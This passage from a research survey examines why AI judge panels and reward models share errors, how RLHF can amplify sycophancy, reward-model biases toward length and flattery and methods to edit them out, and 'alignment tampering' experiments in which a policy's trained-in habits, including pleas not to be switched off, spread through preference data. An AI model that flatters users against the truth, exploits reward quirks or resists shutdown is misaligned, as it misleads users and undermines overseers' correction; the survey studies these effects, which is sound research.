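| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The formula for effective votes also works in reverse. Solving it for the correlation gives

$$\rho = \frac{m/n_{\text{eff}} - 1}{m - 1},$$

so nine judges worth exactly two votes have ρ = (4.5 − 1)/8, or about 0.44. This is the figure that Kohli measured on RewardBench. The "two votes" of the title is a rounded figure for the other datasets, where correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 give somewhat more.

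On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. In about half of the unanimous mistakes, the judges found a contradiction where most people had not.

Kohli found that the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, which suggests that the shared errors are not just defensible readings of items people disagree about. The RewardBench labels do not depend on a majority of annotators. Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Disagreement among people explained only 7 to 13% of the shortfall on MNLI, depending on how finely the simulation divided the items, but items that are easy for people may still be hard for every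 language model.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling at a higher temperature all left the panel at about 2.2 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94 because their errors became more alike.

Better methods of combining the votes helped only slightly. One standard method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, and on MNLI it did worse than a simple majority vote. Judges who share a mistake agree with each other, and the method counts that agreement as reliability. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. *CARE* models each score as a mixture of true quality and influences common to the judges, such as a taste for long answers. According to Kohli, it has reduced aggregation errors by up to 25%, but a statistical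 model still needs some way to tell a shared preference from quality.

A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of judge model and prompt. Together they were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every single combination. Whether a panel beats its best member also depends on how far ahead that member is. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the panel by 6.5 points, and the other judges outvoted it. To use the best judge alone, a developer needs trusted labels to identify it.

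### What seeds, providers and training data buy

Changing the tuning seed is the least compute-intensive way to vary the models in an ensemble, and it protects against accidents of a single training run. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 test with the largest reward models, it added 2 percentage points. Changing the pretraining seed as well added almost 3 more, but required pretraining five networks. These gains are useful when a policy is strongly optimised, but they do not remove a bias that all five networks learned from the same text and labels.

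Adding a judge from a new provider usually increases independence more than changing the prompt or adding a second model from the same company. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so changing families raises the 1/ρ ceiling by about one vote, from 1.9 to 2.9. The gain was smaller in the nine-judge study, where correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, which raises the ceiling from 2.3 to 2.6. The three most correlated pairs in that study each combined models from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found more independence among ten judges with published weights, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, but there too, family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain the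 shared errors.

How much to discount agreement between two companies' models depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini (0.12), while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair in Kohli's study, probably because it used a different measure and different tasks. A developer would have to measure the correlation on the task at hand, which requires correct answers for at least a sample of it.

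The value of different training data is the least certain, because none of these experiments changed the source of the pretraining text while keeping everything else the same. Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining runs used different samples from one collection. Companies differ in their tuning as well as their data, and all draw on much the same public web. This overlap is a plausible main cause of the remaining correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests it as one of three causes, along with similar preference training and similar architectures. If truly different data cut the correlation among Kohli's nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20, the panel would be worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2, which by his estimate would close about half of the gap to an independent panel.

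Even a fully independent source may fail to correct a panel's errors if it gets only one vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that replacing one vote in a panel with an odd number of judges can change a right-or-wrong verdict only where the panel is split by a single vote, such as five to four. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, replacing one of them with a perfect judge would still leave eight wrong votes against one. An independent source can correct errors shared by the whole panel only if it can overrule the panel.

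## Human raters who share the habits of the text

Human raters have many of the same beliefs and habits as the people who wrote the text that base models learned from. Their judgement is therefore less independent of those models than it may seem, even though raters have no pretrained weights to inherit.

One such habit is going along with what another person has just said. Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model agrees with a user who is wrong.

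### When tuning increases sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when tuning strengthens this habit. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. Some of the starting model's possible answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake.

Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Adding up the formula for the tuned policy within each group gives

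$$p_{\text{tuned}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Tuning therefore increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the change small if the starting model almost never agrees with the false claim. Agreement increases a lot only if the starting model sometimes agrees and the reward favours the answers in which it does.

With a strong KL penalty, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the condition reduces to a comparison of mean scores. With a weaker penalty, the highest-scoring answers in each group dominate the averages, which can reverse the outcome. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten correcting answers score 0, and the tenth, an unusually good explanation, scores 3. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, tuning with β = 2 raises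 agreement to 55%, but tuning with β = 0.5 lowers it to 15%. This reversal is possible only with groups of answers, because β could not change the direction if there were just one right and one wrong answer.

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule based on ranks. If a share U of the starting model's answers score no higher than a given answer, sampling multiplies that answer's probability by roughly N·U^(N−1). For 16 samples, the factor is about 7.4 for an answer at the 95th percentile and 0.0005 for one at the median. Sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented near the top of the ranking.

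### From raters' votes to the reward

The reward model learns to favour agreement from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues average, across these pairs, the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters, this average equals the gap between the mean scores of the agreeing and correcting answers. Otherwise, the gap is still positive as long as the average log-odds exceed an allowance for the reward model's errors.

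A majority of votes for agreement does not guarantee that its average log-odds of winning are positive. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons, while the other tenth are so bad that they win only 1%. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds are −0.09, because the few answers that almost always lose lower the average more than the many narrow winners raise it.

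Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if they know the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching a user's views after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters might also hold the user's false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if this matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers, but they did not test this.

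The two causes affect independence differently. A rater who shares a misconception with the user probably shares it with many writers of web pages too, whereas a rater who is only being kind knows the correct answer but gives a label that doesn't reflect it.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the tilt, Shapira and colleagues used three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from *TruthfulQA*, the trivia collection TriviaQA and other question sets. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's earlier answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to correct it.

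The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions and similar for all three reward models. On the remaining prompts, the scores favoured correction, so tuning should make the policy less sycophantic there. Some of the higher scores for agreeing answers may reflect style, since the instruction to be supportive could also have made answers more enthusiastic, and the study did not control for sentiment or length.

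The tilt was about as common on TruthfulQA as on TriviaQA. Only TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, so shared false beliefs should have produced more tilt there. The similar rates suggest a general preference for agreement, although the comparison was not designed to separate the two causes.

The team then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and used a reward model to choose among N answers from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The selection rule nearly guarantees this, but the team had measured the tilt on answers from other models, so the result does show that the tilt carries over to another model's answers. A version of the Llama model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism,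 because the team compared existing public models instead of tuning one with the reward models it had measured.

Fein and colleagues examined newer reward models and kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested no answer. They then added a suggested answer and counted how often the reward model favoured it.

| Reward model | Favoured a wrong suggestion | Favoured a right suggestion |
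|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A misconception learned from the web can't easily explain the middle column, because each reward model ranked these answers correctly without the suggestion. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models descend from the same pretrained network, so the difference between 31% and 58% must come from later training. Sycophancy in reward models therefore appears to depend heavily on the preference data and training method, not just the starting weights.

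### The preference for familiar text

The preference for familiar text, the source of the λ term described earlier, is more directly connected to the base model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues trace it to established findings in cognitive psychology. Correct answers may also be more probable, which would make a simple correlation between log-probability and human ratings misleading, so they compared answers matched for correctness.

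The matching makes it possible to estimate λ, the weight of the log-probability in the reward. If two answers to a prompt are equally useful, the Bradley–Terry formula leaves only the difference in familiarity:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \lambda\left[\log \pi_0(A) - \log \pi_0(B)\right].$$

The weight λ is the slope of the raters' log-odds against the difference in log-probability. Suppose A is 7.4 times as probable as B under the base model, a difference of 2 in log-probability, and raters choose A 60% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41, so λ is about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the exponent 1 + λ/β derived earlier is 3, so even this mild preference cubes the starting odds.

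The matched comparisons supported a positive λ, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity or grammar, and better writing may be more probable. Longer answers have lower total log-probabilities, so a preference for brevity or detail could also affect the estimate. The measured weight is therefore best read as an upper or lower bound on the effect of familiarity, depending on which influence dominates.

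*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* lists this bias among those that persist however much preference data a developer collects. The reward model and the base model also share it almost by definition, since it raises the scores of text to which the base model already assigns high probability.

### What raters prefer and what the reward model adds

A reward model's bias need not come from its raters. To separate reward models' biases from people's, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed one feature of an answer at a time and asked both people and reward models to choose. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, for example by adding jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The team compared these two rewrites with each other, which reduces the risk that a judge responds to traces of rewriting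 in only one version.

The test covered 100 questions for each of five features, with three human judgements per pair. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and the paper's authors judged the fifth, vagueness. The four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, were all trained on the Skywork preference data.

| Feature strengthened | How often raters chose it | How often reward models chose it |
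|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Vagueness | Much less than the reward models | About 61% |
| List structure | About 90% | About 90% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Somewhat below the raters |

The raters liked lists, and the reward models reproduced that preference. Raters usually chose the shorter answer, whereas the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. Jargon had little effect on the reward models' scores, although people clearly disliked it.

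The training data offer a partial explanation. In 2,500 of the Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54% of the time. Jargon in natural answers may accompany expertise, but the rewrites added only jargon. A reward model can learn that jargon is associated with preferred answers without learning what people valued in those answers. For length, however, the labels in the training data showed about the same relationship as those in the controlled test, so they do not obviously explain why the reward models favoured longer answers. The base models could be responsible, but the study did not vary the training data and the base model separately.

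The reward models and the raters chose flattering answers at similar rates, but they disagreed on 41% of the pairs. If the raters choose flattery half the time, a reward model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them on 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for the human raters. Replacing people with those judges would have made sycophancy worse, although Shapira and colleagues suggest AI oversight and written rules as ways to avoid biases in human feedback. Newer judges may behave differently.

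### Correcting biases that someone has named

Researchers know about the biases toward length, lists and flattery, so they can measure them and try to remove them. To do this, Bharadwaj and colleagues made extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the preferred answer as the winner. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature cut the average gap between the reward models' and raters' preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed scores on RewardBench.

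This method always pushes against the chosen feature, even if raters like it. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than the raters did, and for these features disagreement on individual pairs rose by about 4 to 5 points, although those changes were within the margin of error.

Fein and colleagues edited reward models without retraining them. To find the direction associated with hedging in the network's final internal state, a list of numbers h, they averaged h over hedged answers, subtracted the average over the same answers without the hedge, and scaled the difference to a vector p of length 1. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

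$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting α to 1 removes the component completely. The same method works for length and for the position of an answer in a list of options. On *RewardBench 2*, correcting for length reduced the correlation between length and score in the DeBERTa-based model from 0.61 to 0.07. Applying all three corrections lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the length-corrected reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

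Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. For the Skywork reward model built on Llama, the correlation between the confidence level it favoured and whether it had picked the right answer fell from 0.35 to 0.13 when α was 1. Earlier attempts to train reward models not to favour long answers had a different side effect, causing several newer models to score wordy correct answers too low.

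This kind of correction did not work well for sycophancy or for the model-style bias described earlier. Removing the direction for user agreement made the reward models less likely to favour right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Agreement with the user seems to share a direction with signals that the reward models need to identify good answers.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, developed a method that chooses among several corrections. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each attribute, the team trained a small network to detect it in the reward model's internal state, using measurements such as word counts and, for most attributes, rewrites that add or remove it. They then found the direction C in which the internal state changes with the attribute and adjusted w, the weights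 of the reward model's last layer:

$$w' = w - s\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

The method sets the strength s separately for each attribute, so that the edit changes the scores as much as possible without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how closely the scores follow them and how much each edit changes the scores. This ranking requires no preference labels. The table shows average accuracy across five reward models when the method combines several edits, with RRM, a retraining method, for comparison.

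| Test | Original | RRM retraining | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain comes from a test that makes such edits look especially good. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. Any edit that weakens the preference for length should raise scores there, even if it also causes errors on pairs where the longer answer was better. RM-Bench-Hard likewise includes only pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style.

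The tuning experiments are a better check. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with the original and edited versions of a Mistral-based reward model. The Qwen policy's answers grew from an average of 274 words to 331 with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited one. Their quality on a ten-point scale was 4.29 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. For the Llama policy, quality was about the same with either reward. The original reward raised sycophancy in both policies, while the edited reward reduced it below its starting level.

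That does not contradict what Fein and colleagues found, because the tuning experiments did not test whether the policies also agreed less often with users who were right. Claude Sonnet 5 graded all the answers, so the results also depend on how far its biases match those of the policies. The Mistral-based reward model had the most room to improve, because it started with the lowest accuracy of the five on two of the three tests.

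### Why the bias needs a name first

All of these corrections start from a feature someone chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed to know which features to add to rejected answers, and Fein and colleagues needed contrasting examples to find a direction. The automatic step in Liu and colleagues' method selects from seven attributes the team listed in advance. When they trained the detector without information about the attributes and matched its features to the attributes afterwards, the average correlation between a feature and its attribute dropped from 0.55 to 0.26, and the edits helped less.

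Ferrara and colleagues showed that raters' votes alone cannot distinguish a bias they all share from real quality. A reward model's scores may follow accuracy as closely as they follow length, so deciding to keep the dependence on accuracy and remove the dependence on length requires a standard from outside the preference data.

This is a greater obstacle for false beliefs than for style. A developer can define length without knowing the answer to any question. To correct the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the developer has to know that it is false, and the correction is unlikely to help with an unrelated misconception. Even the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive requires such knowledge, since it applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong. The penalty is the smallest change to the reward that keeps sycophancy from increasing. In the example with β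 at 2, it subtracts about 0.4 from the score of every agreeing answer. The policy then agrees as often as the starting model did, so any existing sycophancy remains.

### Rater errors that do not come from the text

Some rater errors, such as misclicks and personal tastes, have little to do with what people write online, and more labels average them out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters could share errors that are independent of the text. They suggest that people who label answers under sustained stress may gradually change what they reward, for instance by favouring answers with strong emotional validation. Raters with the same workload and exposure to distressing material could change in the same direction, and averaging their votes would then not remove the effect. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing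 it, but no data. If the effect exists, the base model probably lacks it, so comparing the model before and after tuning could reveal it.

Common misconceptions are much less likely to be independent, because raters and web writers often learned them from the same schools, media and conversations. Researchers measure the preference for familiar text in a way that links it to the base model. Polite agreement falls somewhere in between, because people show it in both writing and labelling, but the results for the two Llama-based reward models suggest that the choice of preference data can change it a great deal.

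None of these studies measured the overlap directly. A researcher could measure it by giving raters questions that a base model gets wrong, with the model's wrong answer listed among several other plausible ones. If raters who err choose the model's answer more often than its general appeal would predict, their labels share the model's errors. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison between pairs of models. A study of human raters would need some who answer without looking anything up and others who can check, since professional labellers may do either.

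## When the policy writes the answers that raters compare

Even raters who check every fact can choose only among the answers they are shown. Those answers mostly come from the policy or a closely related model, so the policy's habits affect what a reward model can learn from the preference data. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that tuning can amplify a habit the raters dislike if it happens to appear in the policy's better answers. They use "alignment tampering" for any case in which the model in training influences the preference data in a way that strengthens an unwanted behaviour. Despite the name, the model need not intend this or be aware that it is in training.

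### A keyword attached to the better answers

The team chose mentioning "AI" in answers about unrelated subjects as the habit to study because it is easy to count. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of example answers from GPT-4.1-mini. For answers that mentioned "AI", they told GPT-4.1-mini to be extremely accurate and safe. For most of the others, they asked for text that orders the user to do harmful things without any warning. The fine-tuned policy mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its answers when the prompt contained "can you", and in 11.8% otherwise.

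The policy then went through ordinary preference training. It wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 ranked the four, and the best and worst became a preference pair. As a check, 20 people recruited online picked the best and worst answers for about 1,000 prompts.

| Where the keyword appeared | GPT-4.1's labels | Human labels |
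|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer only | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Rejected answer only | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both answers | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither answer | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. In the training data, it chose answers with the keyword because the alternatives were much worse.

### How a disliked keyword earns a higher score

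The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels had the opposite preference, scoring the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of 1,000 new pairs with similar content.

A small model shows how this can happen. Let q be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, let k be 1 if the answer contains the keyword, and let the score be

$$r = a\,q + b\,k.$$

If all the good answers contain the keyword and none of the poor ones do, the gap between a good and a poor answer is always a + b, where a is the weight on quality and b is the weight on the keyword. The gap is 2 for a rater who values quality at 3 and the keyword at −1, and also for a rater who values both at 1, so the two give the same labels at the same rates. The reward model can therefore fit these labels equally well with a positive or a negative b. Ferrara and colleagues found a similar ambiguity for a bias that all annotators share, but here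 it arises even if the raters have no bias.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the general condition, which they call latent positivity. Every combination of the features that affect people's preferences must have some chance of appearing in the data, for both answers in a pair. Perfectly correlated features cannot be separated, and separating strongly correlated ones takes a lot of data. In their example, complete answers are seldom short, so the labels provide little evidence of how much people would like an answer that was both complete and short.

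PPO raised the keyword's rate from 0.194 to 1.00, and so did direct training on the preference pairs. The PPO runs used a β of only 0.001, so the KL penalty barely constrained the policy. Best-of-N sampling raised the rate from 0.20 with one sample to 0.60 with 16. The answers also improved, because the reward model had learned to favour quality as well as the keyword.

The "can you" trigger was not essential. A policy trained without it used the keyword in 45.4% of its answers regardless of the prompt, and best-of-16 sampling raised that to 97.2%. Best-of-N sampling also amplified all nine other habits that Hahm and colleagues tested, including praise for Tesla, claims that one sex is superior, and pleas by the model not to be switched off.

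### Outside reward models with no taste for the keyword

Using reward models that were not trained on these labels did not solve the problem. The team tried four public ones, three built on Llama and one on Gemma, so none shared a family with the Qwen policy. All four usually scored the version without "AI" higher when the content was similar, but the keyword still became more common as each selected from more of the policy's answers.

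The table shows how much higher or lower the average score was for answers with the keyword. The last row is the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels. Each model has its own scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Reward model | Answers with similar content | The policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | −1.57 | +6.54 |
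| QRM | −0.36 | +1.02 |
| Trained on the policy's pairs | +0.61 | +8.48 |

When the content was similar, Skywork scored answers with the keyword about 4.5 points lower on average. But the policy's answers with the keyword were so much better than its other answers that they still scored 31 points higher on average. The reward model was not mistaken in scoring them higher, since a careful person would also prefer a sound answer with an odd word in it to instructions to do something dangerous.

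This is the paper's most informative result about independence, because the amplification required no shared error. The reward models came from other families, were trained on other preference data, and penalized the keyword, but they still selected for it.

Hahm and colleagues used the outside models only for best-of-N sampling, and reinforcement learning might have given different results. Suppose a policy writes a good answer with the keyword 42% of the time, a poor answer without it 57% of the time, and a good answer without it 1% of the time. An accurate reward model scores these 2, 0 and 3. With 16 samples, a good answer without the keyword is usually absent, and the selected answer contains the keyword about 85% of the time. Under the formula for the tuned policy, a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.5 gives a similar 83%, but a β of 0.1 gives less than 1%, because the best answer's 1-point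 advantage outweighs its rarity. An accurate reward can therefore separate quality from the keyword if the policy sometimes writes good answers without it and the KL penalty is weak enough. If the reward model has learned to favor the keyword, weakening the penalty makes the policy use it more.

### Breaking the link

The team trained two more policies to test whether the link between quality and keyword causes the amplification. In one, answers with and without the keyword were of similar quality. The keyword then appeared only in the preferred answer in 5.74% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 9.21%, and best-of-N sampling did not amplify it.

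In the other, the answers with the keyword were only slightly better. For example, both answers might recommend something risky, with the keyword version a little less harmful. As a result, the keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 22.56% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.66%. The keyword rate rose from 11.0% to 33.2% with 16 samples. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so even a slight difference in quality can produce lopsided labels.

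The team then tested whether the tampered preference data could affect a policy that lacked the link. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations, trained reward models from them on the tampered pairs, and ran PPO. At the checkpoint with the best answers, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. The data can therefore increase keyword use in another model, but the effect is far weaker than in the original policy, and chance may account for part of the Llama increase.

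### Repeated training and more robust reward models

Developers often collect new preference pairs from the tuned policy and retrain the reward model, which can correct errors that appear only after tuning. Hahm and colleagues did this for five rounds, restarting each time from the initial policy with a new reward model. The keyword spread quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and little in the fifth. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

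This is because nearly all the policy's answers contained the keyword by the end of the first round. Of the roughly 10,000 pairs added over four rounds, about 95% had the keyword in both answers. The new labels diluted the old pattern but included almost no pairs in which raters preferred an answer without the keyword to one with it.

The team also tried three methods designed to stop reward models from learning irrelevant features. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the reward model can use. WARM averages the weights of several reward models that started from the same network. RRM adds pairs in which the rejected answer comes from another prompt, so that irrelevant features more often appear in both answers. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the tuned policy's answer to the initial policy's, with ties counting as half.

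| Method | Scored the keyword higher, similar content | Highest keyword rate under PPO | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 1.00 | Above 0.9 |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

InfoRM and RRM slowed the spread of the keyword but lost most of the improvement in quality. WARM kept the improvement but rewarded the keyword most strongly. As in other ensembles trained on one set of labels, every member had learned to reward it. Under best-of-N sampling, the keyword spread at about the same rate with all three methods.

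Detecting the problem may be easier than fixing it. The policy's answers to a triggered prompt fall into two clusters, and the reward model gives one cluster much higher scores. A statistical test for this pattern flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and 2 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which was the trigger. But 56% of the flagged prompts did not contain the trigger, so the test is more useful for screening a model than for judging individual prompts. The project page for *Alignment Tampering* concludes that changing the reward model is not enough and developers need to separate quality from the unwanted behaviour when they generate answers, label them or tune the policy.

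### Whether the link arises by itself

Hahm and colleagues built the link deliberately, and they say it is still an open question whether such a link emerges in standard training. Their main experiment also used an extreme contrast between good and harmful answers. Their policy with weakly linked answers better indicates what an accidental link might do, but they engineered that policy too.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case that is similar in some respects. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI traced this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with these words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7%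 of the mentions of "goblin".

The habit then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI also found many examples with creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which the model's own rewarded answers become training examples for later models. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The case shows that a word can spread along with a rewarded style and return to the training data through the model's own answers. It is weaker evidence for alignment tampering, because this reward directly favoured the creature words, whereas the four outside reward models penalised "AI".

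Overused words raise a similar difficulty. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Meta's instruction-tuned Llama used certain words much more often than the base version did, and that people preferred texts containing many of them. Those words could have spread because they appeared in better answers. But raters may also like the words themselves, or treat them as a sign of quality when skimming, in which case the bias comes from the raters.

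### Answers that the policy never offers

In the keyword experiment, good answers without "AI" were rare. Some kinds of answer may be missing from the comparisons, and raters who would have preferred them cannot express that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with people's values.

The study used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. About 15,000 people in five countries chose among answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations or writing help, and their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their average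 positions were on the secular and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' positions.

Preference datasets usually contain at most four answers per prompt. When the models wrote four answers independently, on average 15% of the sets of four included a traditional answer and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If about one answer in 25 is traditional, an independently drawn set of four would include one 15% of the time, and a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt for a 60% chance of including one. That is far more than a rater can comfortably compare. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, did not reliably help.

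Using more models may not help much either. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, using a similarity measure on which 1 means practically the same meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Repeated answers from a single model were even more alike, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

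*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that those figures overstate the problem. Answers to the same prompt are similar even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a language and a format. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.71 between two models does not show that their answers express the same idea. Some effect remained, since the pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Nobody has yet measured how varied people's answers to these prompts would be.

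Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. If a developer drew four such answers at random, all four would use the river metaphor about 52% of the time. In those cases, the rater's choice couldn't show whether they would have liked a different metaphor.

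### Varying the answers on purpose

Zhang and colleagues recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by prompting one model for four responses that represent "diverse values". The prompt names no particular value, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models could already write such answers but seldom did so by default.

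To test whether the extra variety improved training, the team kept the rater fixed and changed only the answers. They instructed the rater, GPT-4o, to choose whichever answer better fitted one of the four values. It labelled three sets of answers to the same prompts: independent samples from a single Llama model, independent samples from 21 models, and answers from the Llama model with the diversity prompt. The team then tuned Llama models on each set and had the same rater compare the tuned models with the originals.

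The tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance with either independently sampled set, even though the judge had applied the same preference consistently. They won about 70 to 90% of the time with the deliberately varied set, so one model with the diversity prompt was more useful than 21 models without it. The judge agreed with hand labels on only 78 to 86% of test pairs, but every condition used the same judge, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

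Asking for several different answers at once, as Zhang and colleagues did, may bring out more alternatives than asking repeatedly for one original answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the metaphor prompt in five ways, such as asking for an original metaphor without clichés. The answers became much more varied by measures of text similarity, and the most common idea became somewhat less common. But the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread, rose only from 3.34 to at most 3.99, a change that was not statistically significant. In the original time-metaphor data, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors.

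Variety alone does not prevent the problem that Hahm and colleagues found. If a model writes traditional answers less well than secular ones, raters may reject the traditional answers for their quality, and the reward model may learn to score traditional values lower. To separate the effect of quality from that of values, the data must include good and poor answers of each kind. One way to get them is to rewrite answers so that only one feature changes, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, though someone has to choose the feature.

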